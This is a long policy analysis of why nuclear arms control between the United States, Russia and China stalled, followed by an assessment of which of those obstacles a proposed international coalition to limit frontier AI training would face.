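With an equal cap of 1,000, the United States and Russia would give up most of their warheads while China added 400. An American president would have to explain to the Senate why a disarmament treaty let China's arsenal grow by two-thirds. A cap of 600 would stop that growth but require even deeper American and Russian cuts. If all three countries halved their arsenals, China would have 300 warheads, the United States 1,850 and Russia 2,300. A freeze would make the present gap permanent, and China has refused to negotiate because its arsenal is so much smaller.

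Any of these rules would also need unusually strict verification. Most of the warheads are in storage, where satellites cannot count them, and China has never accepted the kind of inspections required.

Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on China's nuclear forces, proposed two days after the summit that the three countries limit something easier to count. Each would promise to have no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, the same number as in New START. The promise would be political, with no treaty to ratify, and it would bind each country only as long as the other two kept it. His figures for the three forces are much closer together than their warhead stockpiles:

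| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Room under a limit of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | About 492 | About 208 |
| China, if it loads every launcher | About 642 | About 58 |

Lewis's pledge would not require any country to dismantle anything. Satellites could do the counting, so Russia and China would not have to let in American inspectors. In late 2009, with START I about to expire, the White House had proposed a similar political pledge to Russia. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could let foreign inspectors into the country. Lewis's version avoids that problem because it doesn't need inspectors.

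The limit would still constrain the United States. The Air Force has 50 empty silos it could refill, and the Navy could reopen 56 tubes on its 14 submarines. Filling them all would raise the American total from 659 to as many as 765. Washington would therefore have to give up part of an expansion that Congress has begun to pay for. China would have to stop building launchers at some point, which is the main purpose of the proposal. Lewis argues that increases are hard to reverse once governments have planned for them, so it is better to set a ceiling before anyone reaches it.

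The proposal doesn't limit warheads, a weakness he acknowledges. By the estimates above, the United States could add 1,200 or more warheads to its existing missiles and stay under 700 delivery vehicles. China could move towards matching the American total by loading more warheads on each missile. The three governments would also have to agree on what to count, which would be difficult for empty Chinese silos and for the H-6N, a Chinese bomber that doesn't fit neatly under rules written for American and Russian aircraft.

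Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes closing this gap by having all five NPT nuclear powers freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. That would do more to prevent an arms race if everyone kept the promise. But satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, and only the New START inspectors, who stopped in 2020, ever counted them directly.

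## Which obstacles stopped progress

People who argue about why nuclear disarmament stalled are often explaining different failures, and most of the popular explanations fit only one of them well. The United States and Russia never negotiated a treaty to follow New START. The US Senate never approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). From 2019, the existing treaty limits began to disappear and the nuclear powers turned back towards larger arsenals.

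### Russia, the Senate or Obama's own officials

Writing for Brookings in 2014, former US diplomat Steven Pifer blamed political opposition at home, Russia's refusal to go further, and the Obama administration's own "timidity". His examples of timidity include the long-delayed study of nuclear requirements and Obama's silence on the test ban. A longer list in World Politics Review in 2016 included allies, North Korea, and parts of the Defense and Energy Departments. Both lists are plausible, but neither ranks the causes by importance.

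In a Common Dreams article, Joseph Cirincione called Obama's own bureaucracy the president's biggest foe, though he accepted that "the Russians refused and the Republicans blocked". He wrote that officials who shared Obama's views, mostly in the State Department, were outnumbered by opponents in the Pentagon, and that once Obama stopped pushing in 2011, "the nuclear-industrial complex took over".

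Brad Roberts, the Pentagon official who ran nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013, calls explanations like Cirincione's "simplistic and false" in *On Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament* (2019). He says that officials had to weigh each proposed step against Obama's other promise in Prague, to keep deterrence strong and protect allies, and that they debated this both within and between departments. In Obama's last year, they reviewed every major decision and concluded that the world had become too dangerous for new unilateral steps.

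Roberts has his own record to defend, and his strongest fact partly supports Cirincione. He writes that the Departments of Defense, State and Energy all opposed promising no first use or declaring deterrence of nuclear attack the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons. Biden later said that he and Obama both believed in sole purpose. If so, the bureaucracy was unpersuaded by a policy that the president and vice president favoured. But warhead numbers were what mattered for a treaty, and in 2013 the Joint Chiefs agreed that the United States could cut its deployed strategic warheads by a third.

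Roberts's scorecard of seven objectives that the administration hoped to reach in two terms is more useful than his rebuttal. The administration made some progress where it could act mostly alone, as in reducing the role of nuclear weapons in its own war plans, but it mostly failed where it needed a rival's cooperation. Russia took one of two planned steps. China joined official talks only occasionally, and preferred unofficial meetings where it could complain about American policy without getting an official reply. North Korea moved steadily towards a usable arsenal. The big exception was the agreement with Iran, which Obama's successor abandoned. This pattern suggests that foreign refusal did more damage than resistance in Washington, though resistance in Washington was clearly an obstacle to sole purpose and no first use.

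### Was the goal itself a mistake?

Supporters of deterrence have a more basic objection. Ford, who was an assistant secretary of state in Trump's first term, argues that rivals reduce their arsenals after relations improve, and that Russian and Chinese conduct has removed the conditions for further cuts. He also thinks disarmament campaigns harm democracies more than dictatorships, because voters can put pressure only on democratic governments. His best example is the neutron bomb, which President Jimmy Carter cancelled after a public campaign that Moscow had encouraged. Moscow counted the campaign among its most successful covert influence efforts since the Second World War.

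The neutron bomb has little to do with the years after 2007. Ford himself attributes the renewed interest in abolition after the Cold War largely to policy elites, and Obama kept all three legs of the nuclear triad. Russia's and China's behaviour shows that neither government was prepared to act on abolition, but not that Obama made them behave worse by announcing it as a goal.

Ford's claim about conditions is more plausible but hard to test. In *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, the Norwegian researcher Kjølv Egeland (2022) points out that people usually infer from arms agreements between rivals that tensions have eased, so the same agreements can't also prove that better relations came first. Ford's claim also doesn't fit the timing of New START very well, since Obama and Medvedev agreed to negotiate it less than eight months after Russia's war with Georgia. The Czech political scientist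 Michal Smetana even argues that arms control makes most sense in a crisis (in *The Prague Agenda*, a collection by Smetana, Kazteridis and colleagues, 2018).

Roberts agrees with Ford that the conditions for abolition have to come first, but he would keep abolition as the goal. He argues that the NPT could not function without that goal. He also doubts that voters in democracies would go on supporting deterrence if their leaders told them it was permanent.

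Roberts does think that talk of abolition hardened Senate opposition to the CTBT in 2010 and 2011, because some campaigners promoted the treaty as a step towards disarmament while the administration was presenting it as good for American security. Such talk cannot have created that opposition, since the Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. The goal of abolition probably helped a little abroad. A commentary from the Rising Powers Initiative, a research project, credits the "Prague spirit" and New START for the outcome of the 2010 NPT conference, where Egypt and Brazil compromised and Russia and China chose not to block agreement.

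### Was there any momentum to lose?

Pifer and Cirincione both write as if Obama had a real chance to transform nuclear policy and lost it, but Egeland (2020), in *Who stole disarmament?*, argues that the end of the Cold War never put the world on course for abolition. Governments reduced their arsenals but found a new justification for the weapons they kept, as a hedge against "future uncertainties". On this view, people who want to recover the cooperative spirit of the 1990s are nostalgic for a consensus on abolition that never existed.

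Ford describes American policy in the 1990s in much the same way as Egeland. The Clinton administration wanted to "lead" towards disarmament while keeping enough weapons to "hedge" against a hostile Russia. This account is probably right, because Ford defends deterrence, Egeland criticizes it, and they disagree about almost everything else.

In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, Egeland (2021) applies the same criticism to the four former officials who revived the idea of abolition in 2007. He examines the five *Wall Street Journal* articles they wrote between 2007 and 2013 and concludes that they mostly restated existing policy. The officials presented abolition as a distant vision and the deterrent as essential until abolition is achieved. They described the present as unusually dangerous and proposed practical steps that diplomats had been recommending since the 1960s or earlier. Egeland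 notes that after more than fifty years none of the main steps was complete.

He calls abolition the "sublime object" of this way of thinking, philosopher Slavoj Žižek's term for an ideal that inspires people but is vague enough for everyone to read their own interests into it. In 2017, for example, Japan's foreign minister explained that his government rejected the treaty banning nuclear weapons because Japan's own approach aimed at "a world free of nuclear weapons".

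Egeland is persuasive about the nuclear powers' intentions, since none of them had a plan for reaching zero. But the lack of a plan cannot be why the United States and Russia stopped agreeing on cuts after 2010, because the US stockpile halved during the 1990s, when no nuclear power had one either. His argument explains why further cuts might never have led to abolition, but not why Russia refused to go from 1,550 deployed warheads to about 1,000.

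### When countries do give up their weapons

If arms control doesn't lead to abolition, what does? *A theory of nuclear disarmament* looks for an answer in the few countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and in looser comparisons. Egeland first defines a "hard case", the kind of disarmament that the United States or Russia would have to carry out. It has three features:

- The country dismantles its whole arsenal.
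- It has a working nuclear weapons complex, with agencies, companies and military units that have a stake in keeping the weapons.
- It has a public culture that treats the weapons as necessary, so leaders would have to contradict what they and their predecessors have said for decades.

No past case has all three. The table sets out how Egeland scores the main ones.

| Case | Whole arsenal given up | Strong vested interests | Public culture in favour |
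|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes | Largely | Hardly |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US and Soviet or Russian cuts | No | Arguably in part | No |
| Countries that stopped before building a bomb | Partly, on a generous reading | Partly, on a generous reading | No |
| Bans on landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly |
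| Britain's abolition of the slave trade | Close match | Close match | Close match |

South Africa had built its own bombs, and the state companies and agencies responsible fought to keep them. They did so in private because the government did not admit to having an arsenal until after dismantling it. No president had told voters that the bomb kept them safe. Apartheid was ending, and the foreign ministry thought that disarming and joining the NPT would win the country respect.

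The three former Soviet republics were in the opposite position. Their people had grown up in a state that praised its nuclear weapons, but their new governments had inherited the weapons without a full industry to make and maintain them. Egeland thinks they still had a real choice, because they could eventually have broken the launch codes. Belarus and Ukraine also held tactical weapons that needed no codes. A senior Ukrainian official said that giving up the arsenal would be "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". Russia kept its weapons, although it was in less danger from its neighbours than they were from it. Egeland attributes this to Russia having taken over the Soviet Union's status as a great power and a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

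He concludes that stigma and open political conflict are necessary for a country to give up nuclear weapons. Political upheaval helps but isn't required. Countries have usually acted alone, without waiting for their rivals. He also thinks the NPT hinders disarmament in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, because their leaders can cite it as permission to keep their weapons. As Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair said the treaty "makes it absolutely clear that Britain has the right to possess nuclear weapons".

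These conclusions rest on little evidence, because only four countries have given up nuclear weapons and three of them did so after the Soviet Union collapsed. Suppose half of all countries felt strong pressure from anti-nuclear norms around 1990 and the pressure had no effect. If the four cases were independent, the chance that all four countries felt it would be about 6 percent (0.5⁴). If the three former Soviet republics count as one case, the chance rises to 25 percent, so finding the pressure in all four would not be surprising.

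The theory also does not make clear how much stigma is enough to make a country disarm, so a country that kept its weapons despite some stigma would not refute it, though a single country that disarmed without any would. The effects of stigma are hard to separate from those of other pressures. Egeland acknowledges recent research showing that American threats and rewards did much to stop other countries' weapons programmes.

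Abolition of the slave trade is his closest match, but an imperfect one. Britain abolished the trade during a war with France, despite opposition from powerful financial interests, which suggests that a government can give up something valuable while a rival threatens it. But ending the trade did not leave Britain defenceless, whereas a country that gives up its last nuclear weapon may face an enemy that has secretly kept one.

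Sweden is also a difficult case for Egeland, who cites its decision to abandon a weapons programme during a Soviet nuclear buildup as evidence that countries can choose restraint under threat. But Sweden, for decades a leading advocate of disarmament, joined NATO in 2024, and its prime minister said it might allow nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime. In *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, a review of Egeland's later book, Egel (2025) asks why Sweden changed course when Mexico did not. The obvious answer is that Sweden is much closer to Russia, but Egeland plays down security explanations of this kind.

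Egeland admits that the evidence is limited and invites others to look for cases that would prove him wrong. His most useful finding is that past reductions are a poor guide to whether a nuclear power would give up all its weapons, because a government can make large cuts while still believing in deterrence and keeping its weapons plants open.

### Which causes came too late

Russia was already resisting further cuts by mid-2011, so later events such as Putin's return to the presidency, the seizure of Crimea, Trump's election and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine could have prolonged the stall but not started it.

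In *An Unnoticed Crisis* (2015), Arbatov, a leading Russian arms control expert, described the breakdown in arms control as a separate crisis from the one in Ukraine. He wrote that almost every negotiation had stalled at once for the first time since the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (The Moscow Times, 2026) similarly argues that the trouble began before the last treaty ended.

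Several efforts failed at the same time, but different governments were responsible. Russia would not discuss further cuts, the US Senate stood in the way of the test ban, and Pakistan blocked talks on bomb material. Better relations between the US and Russia would have helped mainly with the cuts.

The war in Ukraine did lead Russia to demand more from the United States. By early 2023, according to UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START*, Moscow was calling concessions on the treaty "unjustified" until Washington reconsidered its "hostile policy". An American president could at least have negotiated over missile defence, Russia's main complaint in 2011, but abandoning Ukraine in return for inspections would have been a far greater concession.

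The Senate's resistance came early enough to prevent a second vote on the CTBT, which the Senate had rejected in 1999, but it does not explain why Moscow ignored Obama's offer in June 2013. Russia never tried to find out whether the Senate would object to matching cuts, which the two countries could have made without a new treaty, as they had with tactical weapons in 1991. Roberts says that Obama was willing to reduce to 1,000 warheads reciprocally under New START.

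China's buildup came too late to explain the lack of progress in 2013, when its entire arsenal was about a quarter the size of the deployed force Obama was proposing. By 2026 that arsenal had more than doubled, and China had become Washington's main objection to keeping New START's limits. The demand to include other countries now came from Washington instead of Moscow, and warhead numbers supported it much better than they had supported Moscow's.

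Fear of cheating also came late, since the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty until July 2014.

### What might have happened otherwise

If the Senate had been willing to ratify anything Obama signed, the United States would have joined the CTBT, although the treaty would still have needed several other countries to join before it could take effect. Obama could also have offered Russia the binding limit on missile defence that it was asking for, which was the most important option nobody tried.

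Roberts gives two explanations for Russia's refusal. He writes that the Russians had no interest in further talks without some movement on missile defence, which suggests that a concession might have worked. He also blames Putin's strategy of confronting the West, in which case a concession would probably have failed. At an unofficial meeting, a Russian participant asked him why Russia should join measures to build confidence and security in Europe when the Americans already had "too much of both". That question and Russia's indifference to the cancellation of the SM-3 IIB interceptor seem to fit the second explanation better, but neither is conclusive.

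Russia's conditions required concessions that the Senate would not approve, so Obama could not offer them, and nobody learned whether Russia meant what it said.

Counting only the votes that took place also understates the Senate's influence. Egeland describes how Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence for most of the 1960s, asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he feared that a smaller request would damage his credibility. Obama seems to have made a similar calculation about the test ban. Presidents who expect to lose a vote may never ask for one, so nobody finds out whether they would have lost.

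If Obama had cut unilaterally to 1,000 deployed warheads, Russia would probably not have followed. Roberts sees no evidence that this kind of political pressure can make Moscow or Beijing do so. The one good precedent is from 1991, when Gorbachev answered the American withdrawal of tactical weapons with promises of his own. But Gorbachev wanted deep cuts, and in 2013 Putin was saying that Russia could not allow its nuclear forces to become less effective. The United States would still have had a smaller force that its own military considered sufficient, so Pifer's charge of timidity is fair here, even though more courage would not have produced a treaty.

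Removing the contractors' influence would probably have changed even less in Moscow. Cirincione gives no example of a company blocking a negotiation. Egeland points out that each new generation of weapons tends to cost more per unit than the last, so the industry can prosper while the number of weapons falls. Contractors wanted to replace all three legs of the triad, and New START allowed that. The influence of contractors and their allies in government may well explain why the replacement programme grew so large, but it doesn't explain why Russia refused to negotiate.

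The influence of allies is harder to judge. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist whom Roberts criticises, argued that they frustrated Obama's nuclear goals until the end of his presidency. They did help to keep American nuclear bombs in Europe and to stop a promise of no first use in 2016. But three American government departments also opposed that promise, so Obama would have faced strong opposition even without the allies. There is no sign that allies prevented the one-third cut he proposed in Berlin.

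A change of president made more difference once there were agreements to undo. Obama stayed in the INF Treaty for two and a half years after accusing Russia of violating it, but Trump left both that treaty and the agreement with Iran. Biden extended New START within two weeks of taking office. According to Roberts, policy also came to depend more on the president because the United States had closed several institutions that used to work on these problems, including its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Even the Czech foreign ministry, which had held a yearly conference on the "Prague Agenda" since 2011, stopped holding it when Obama was leaving office. Smetana writes that its diplomats by then saw nuclear disarmament, like world peace, as a distant ideal.

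The nuclear powers might have refused a deadline for abolition, since the Rising Powers Initiative commentary says they refused to accept any deadlines at the 2010 NPT conference. Experience with firmer dates is mixed. START I's expiry in December 2009 pushed Washington and Moscow to finish New START four months later, but New START's own expiry in February 2026 produced no successor. A date seems to help governments that already want an agreement. Without a deadline, leaders could keep endorsing abolition without having to act on it, which made the stall easier to tolerate but probably didn't cause it.

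Cheating would matter far more if arsenals were close to zero than it has so far. Obama's 2010 nuclear review said that abolition would require enforcement strong enough to deter violations. Roberts thinks this would mean limiting the veto in the UN Security Council, and he cites the Council's failure to respond effectively when Syria violated the ban on chemical weapons. No nuclear power has yet cut its arsenal deeply enough for this problem to have stopped it.

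### The obstacles ranked

The table ranks nine obstacles by how much further disarmament would probably have gone between 2011 and 2026 if that obstacle alone had been missing. The order involves judgement, especially in the middle. Linkage comes first because Russia stated its conditions openly and at the right time. Unequal forces come second because they were probably the main reason for those conditions, though this is an inference about Russian motives. Hostility between Russia and the West has no separate row because its main effect was to make Russia's conditions harder to meet.

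| Rank | Obstacle | Effect | Main evidence | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linkage | Started the stall in US-Russian cuts and prolonged it | Russia's conditions were clear by mid-2011 and included Ukraine by 2023 | High on timing; low on whether meeting the conditions would have worked |
| 2 | Unequal arsenals and conventional forces | Started the stall and prolonged it | Russia relied on nuclear weapons to offset stronger US conventional forces and had fewer missiles and bombers | Medium |
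| 3 | Ratification | Started the CTBT stall; prolonged the one in US-Russian cuts | No test-ban vote after 2010; no binding limits on missile defence to offer Russia | High for the CTBT; medium for the rest |
| 4 | Third parties | Prolonged the stall; helped reverse earlier gains | Russia's demand for wider talks in 2013; US insistence on including China in 2026 | Low for 2013; high for 2026 |
| 5 | Change of leaders | Reversed earlier gains | Trump left the INF Treaty and the Iran agreement | Medium, since Russia had already violated the INF Treaty |
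| 6 | Fear of cheating | Reversed earlier gains | Russia's banned missile gave Washington its main stated reason for leaving the INF Treaty | Medium; its importance near zero is untested |
| 7 | Allies | Prolonged the stall | Bombs stayed in Europe; no promise of no first use in 2016 | High that they objected; low that they were decisive |
| 8 | Vested interests | Prolonged the stall | The US replacement programme grew far beyond the 2010 plan | Medium for spending; low for the missing treaty |
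| 9 | A goal without a deadline | Prolonged the stall | Governments could endorse abolition without doing anything by a set date | Low |

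## Which of these obstacles an AI restraint coalition would face

An AI restraint coalition would be a group of states that agree to limit or halt development of the most capable AI systems and try to bring others in. Nobody has formed one. Such a coalition would face most of the obstacles that stalled nuclear disarmament, and several would be harder to overcome because AI is profitable, private companies own it, and the United States is far ahead of China in the chips it requires.

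### What the coalition would do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group which warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, has drafted a detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the coalition together. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

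Companies give an AI model its abilities by training it, and the number of arithmetic operations roughly measures the computing this takes. Coalition members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to cover a run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, which took about four times the limit. People could still use existing AI.

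Better methods can produce a better model from the same amount of computing, so members would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. To enforce the training limit, they would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect data centres. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach the level where monitoring starts and about four years to reach the level where training is banned.

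Scher and colleagues admit that, as a result, countries would give up useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspectors might learn secrets, and the United States would lose its technological lead.

The draft has less detail on how the limits would end, which Finke (2026) addresses in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke looked at comparable treaties, including START I, the NPT and the ABM Treaty, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Finke suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

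### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. At a summit in Washington in September, they promised a regular dialogue on its "risks and benefits" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to use it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

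AI came up at Shenzhen on 19 November, although the three-way declaration with Putin did not mention it. Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Even if both sides keep it, it covers only how armed forces use AI and would not limit how capable companies could make their systems.

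Trump has shown little interest in going further. Before the September talks, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

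Some members of Congress want more regulation of the most capable AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

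### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that they repeatedly cite the same differences. AI is software and is hard to monitor. It changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and private companies dominate it. There is also no worldwide agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

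Henry Kissinger, one of the four men who revived the idea of abolition in 2007, and the political scientist Graham Allison made a similar comparison in 2023. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises their argument. Kissinger and Allison stressed that AI is privately owned, that it is digital, and that arms negotiations are slow, so the technology may have moved on before the diplomats finish. They still recommended talks with China.

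Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences, partly because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

### Linkage to chips and Taiwan

Linkage did the most to stop US-Russian cuts, and it would probably be a bigger problem for AI. Russia had to bring missile defence into talks about warheads, whereas chips would be part of any AI talks from the start, because the coalition would have to count them and Washington already withholds the best ones from Beijing. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. The new rules also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

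Taiwan is even harder to keep out. A single foundry there makes the chips that supply almost all the computing power behind leading AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Beijing claims the island as its own. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump at the same meeting where they discussed AI. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan, and trade and Taiwan are also the two subjects most closely tied to AI.

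A crisis over Taiwan could also make the inspections harder. Tracking new chips is practical because so few factories make them. If governments responded by building plants elsewhere, inspectors would have more places to watch.

But the link to chips could also help. Obama could not offer Russia a binding limit on missile defence because the Senate would have rejected it. A president can loosen export controls on chips without a treaty, and would have less reason to keep them if inspectors could see what China was doing with its chips. It's unclear how much China would concede in return for looser controls. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy, because China was trying to build its own supply.

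### Unequal computing capacity

In nuclear talks, unequal forces made it hard to find a rule that both sides would accept. The gap in AI computing is wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the five largest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million, of which the five US companies owned about 14 million and Chinese companies about 1 million.

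The table shows what some simple limits on total capacity would do, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| Rule | Five US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Equal cap of 1 million | 1.0 (a cut of 93%) | 1.0 (no change) |
| Equal cap of 5 million | 5.0 (a cut of 65%) | 5.0 (five times as much) |
| Everyone halves | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone freezes | 14.2 | 1.0 |

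The United States would refuse either equal cap because its companies would have to switch off most of their chips. Under the higher cap, China's capacity would also grow fivefold. China would refuse the freeze because it would make the fourteen-to-one gap in capacity permanent. China will not freeze nuclear stockpiles either, where the gap with the United States is about six to one. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly for the same reason. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will not see such an offer on AI as fair.

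A freeze might nevertheless hurt China less than it seems to. China's share of the world's capacity has been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If that forecast is right, a freeze now would probably leave China with a larger share than it would have in 2028 without one. By the same reasoning, the United States would gain by delaying a freeze. A Chinese government that expected to catch up in the 2030s would refuse one anyway.

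These figures leave out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers can use. They also depend on what is counted, as the totals did under New START's bomber rule. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, citing the same Epoch data, puts China's share at about 11 percent measured by electricity use. If China has 5 percent of the computing power and uses 11 percent of the electricity, it gets less than half the world average amount of computing from each unit of electricity. An equal cap on electricity would therefore favour the United States.

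The MIRI draft avoids much of this by limiting the size of each training run instead of each country's total capacity, so countries would not have to agree on national shares. A million H100s together could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour, so the limit would constrain China as well as the United States. But the United States would have to stop while it was ahead, by about seven months on the estimate Finke uses, and China would still have far fewer chips for running existing models.

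Russia resisted in the nuclear talks because it was weaker in conventional forces, but in AI talks the stronger country would have at least as much reason to resist.

### Ratification and its weaker substitutes

An AI treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, as New START did. The alternatives to a treaty are worse for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

An American president can change the country's nuclear forces by order, as George H. W. Bush did in 1991. But AI models and chips mostly belong to companies, and a president who wanted to impose a years-long halt on training larger models would probably need new powers from Congress.

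Congress could grant those powers by ordinary law, which needs a majority in each house and usually 60 senators to end debate. That is easier than getting the 67 senators a treaty could require. If something like the SAFE AI Act passed, a president could limit American companies and invite China to do the same without a treaty. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and Chinese leaders would know that.

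A political pledge, like the one Jeffrey Lewis proposed for missiles and bombers, would be easier still to make but harder to check. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Without inspections, a pledge on training would depend on trust, and the two governments have not even given matching accounts of what they agreed in Shenzhen about military AI.

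### Third parties

Other countries could catch up much faster in AI than in nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. Russia had a weak case in 2013 for demanding that other nuclear powers join the talks, but the same demand would be reasonable for AI from the outset.

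At present the coalition could meet it more easily than the nuclear powers can. The United States and China have most of the world's AI chips, so at first only those two countries would have to be satisfied, rather than three including Russia. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 Europe will have around 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and other countries outside the United States and China 11 percent, which would leave the two leaders with about 84 percent. The two could offer other governments security and access to computing for permitted uses, and threaten sanctions against those that refused.

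This advantage would shrink as training methods improved, since a country would need fewer chips to build a dangerous model. The research ban is meant to slow those improvements, but it would not bind outsiders.

Members also have a reason to insist on a way out, because an outsider might catch up. Finke recommends letting any member leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event. The period is based on how fast an outsider could build, because the quickest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. New START required three months' notice. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

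### Changes of government

Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Scher and colleagues think an AI halt might have to last decades, so it would face the same risk of withdrawal for longer.

Suppose, for illustration, that each presidential election had a 20 percent chance of producing a president who would leave the agreement. A twenty-year agreement would span five elections and have about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of surviving them all. A five-year agreement would span one or two and have an 80 or 64 percent chance. The drawback of short terms is that governments have to agree again each time one ends. New START lasted its full fifteen years, then expired without a replacement.

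A country that left an AI agreement could also act sooner than one that left a nuclear agreement. When New START expired, the United States needed many months to load more warheads onto its submarines. AI companies would still have their chips and could start larger training runs almost at once. Knowing this, each member would have a reason to prepare in secret and to move first if the agreement seemed about to fail, much as Schelling feared that disarmed countries would race to rebuild their bombs. Finke expects similar behaviour before a fixed expiry date, because developers who were confident that governments would not renew the agreement could spend the last months getting ready.

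### Fear of secret work

Cheating on nuclear limits would matter most if arsenals were close to zero. An AI halt would be that vulnerable to cheating from the start, because one secret project that reached superintelligence could defeat the purpose of the agreement. Fear of cheating ranks sixth among the nuclear obstacles, but it might well rank first for AI.

A secret project would not need many chips. About 6,300 H100s, running for a year at the speed assumed above, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundred times the proposed limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips entered China in 2024 despite American export controls. That is only about 0.5 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, too few to change the balance between the two countries but far more than this run would require.

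The estimate is uncertain, and those smugglers did not have to hide from inspectors or from the Chinese government. It shows that present controls would be inadequate but leaves open whether better ones would work. Scher and colleagues propose combining factory records, intelligence, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

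Chips, however, are harder to detect than bomb material because they are not radioactive. A trained model is even harder to control, since anyone who steals or publishes it can make copies. Testing whether a model is dangerous is also difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe how INF inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Experts have no comparable measurement for AI models that they would all accept.

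Limiting the amount of computing avoids that problem, because inspectors can check what the chips are doing without judging the model. They cannot check the research ban this way, because a few people can develop a better training method without a large data centre. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find them. Verifying the ban is the weakest part of the plan, and it becomes more important every year the agreement lasts.

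Even the checks on chips would be intrusive. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to data centres, where they might learn military and commercial secrets. China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear warheads, and American companies would have their own objections.

### Allies

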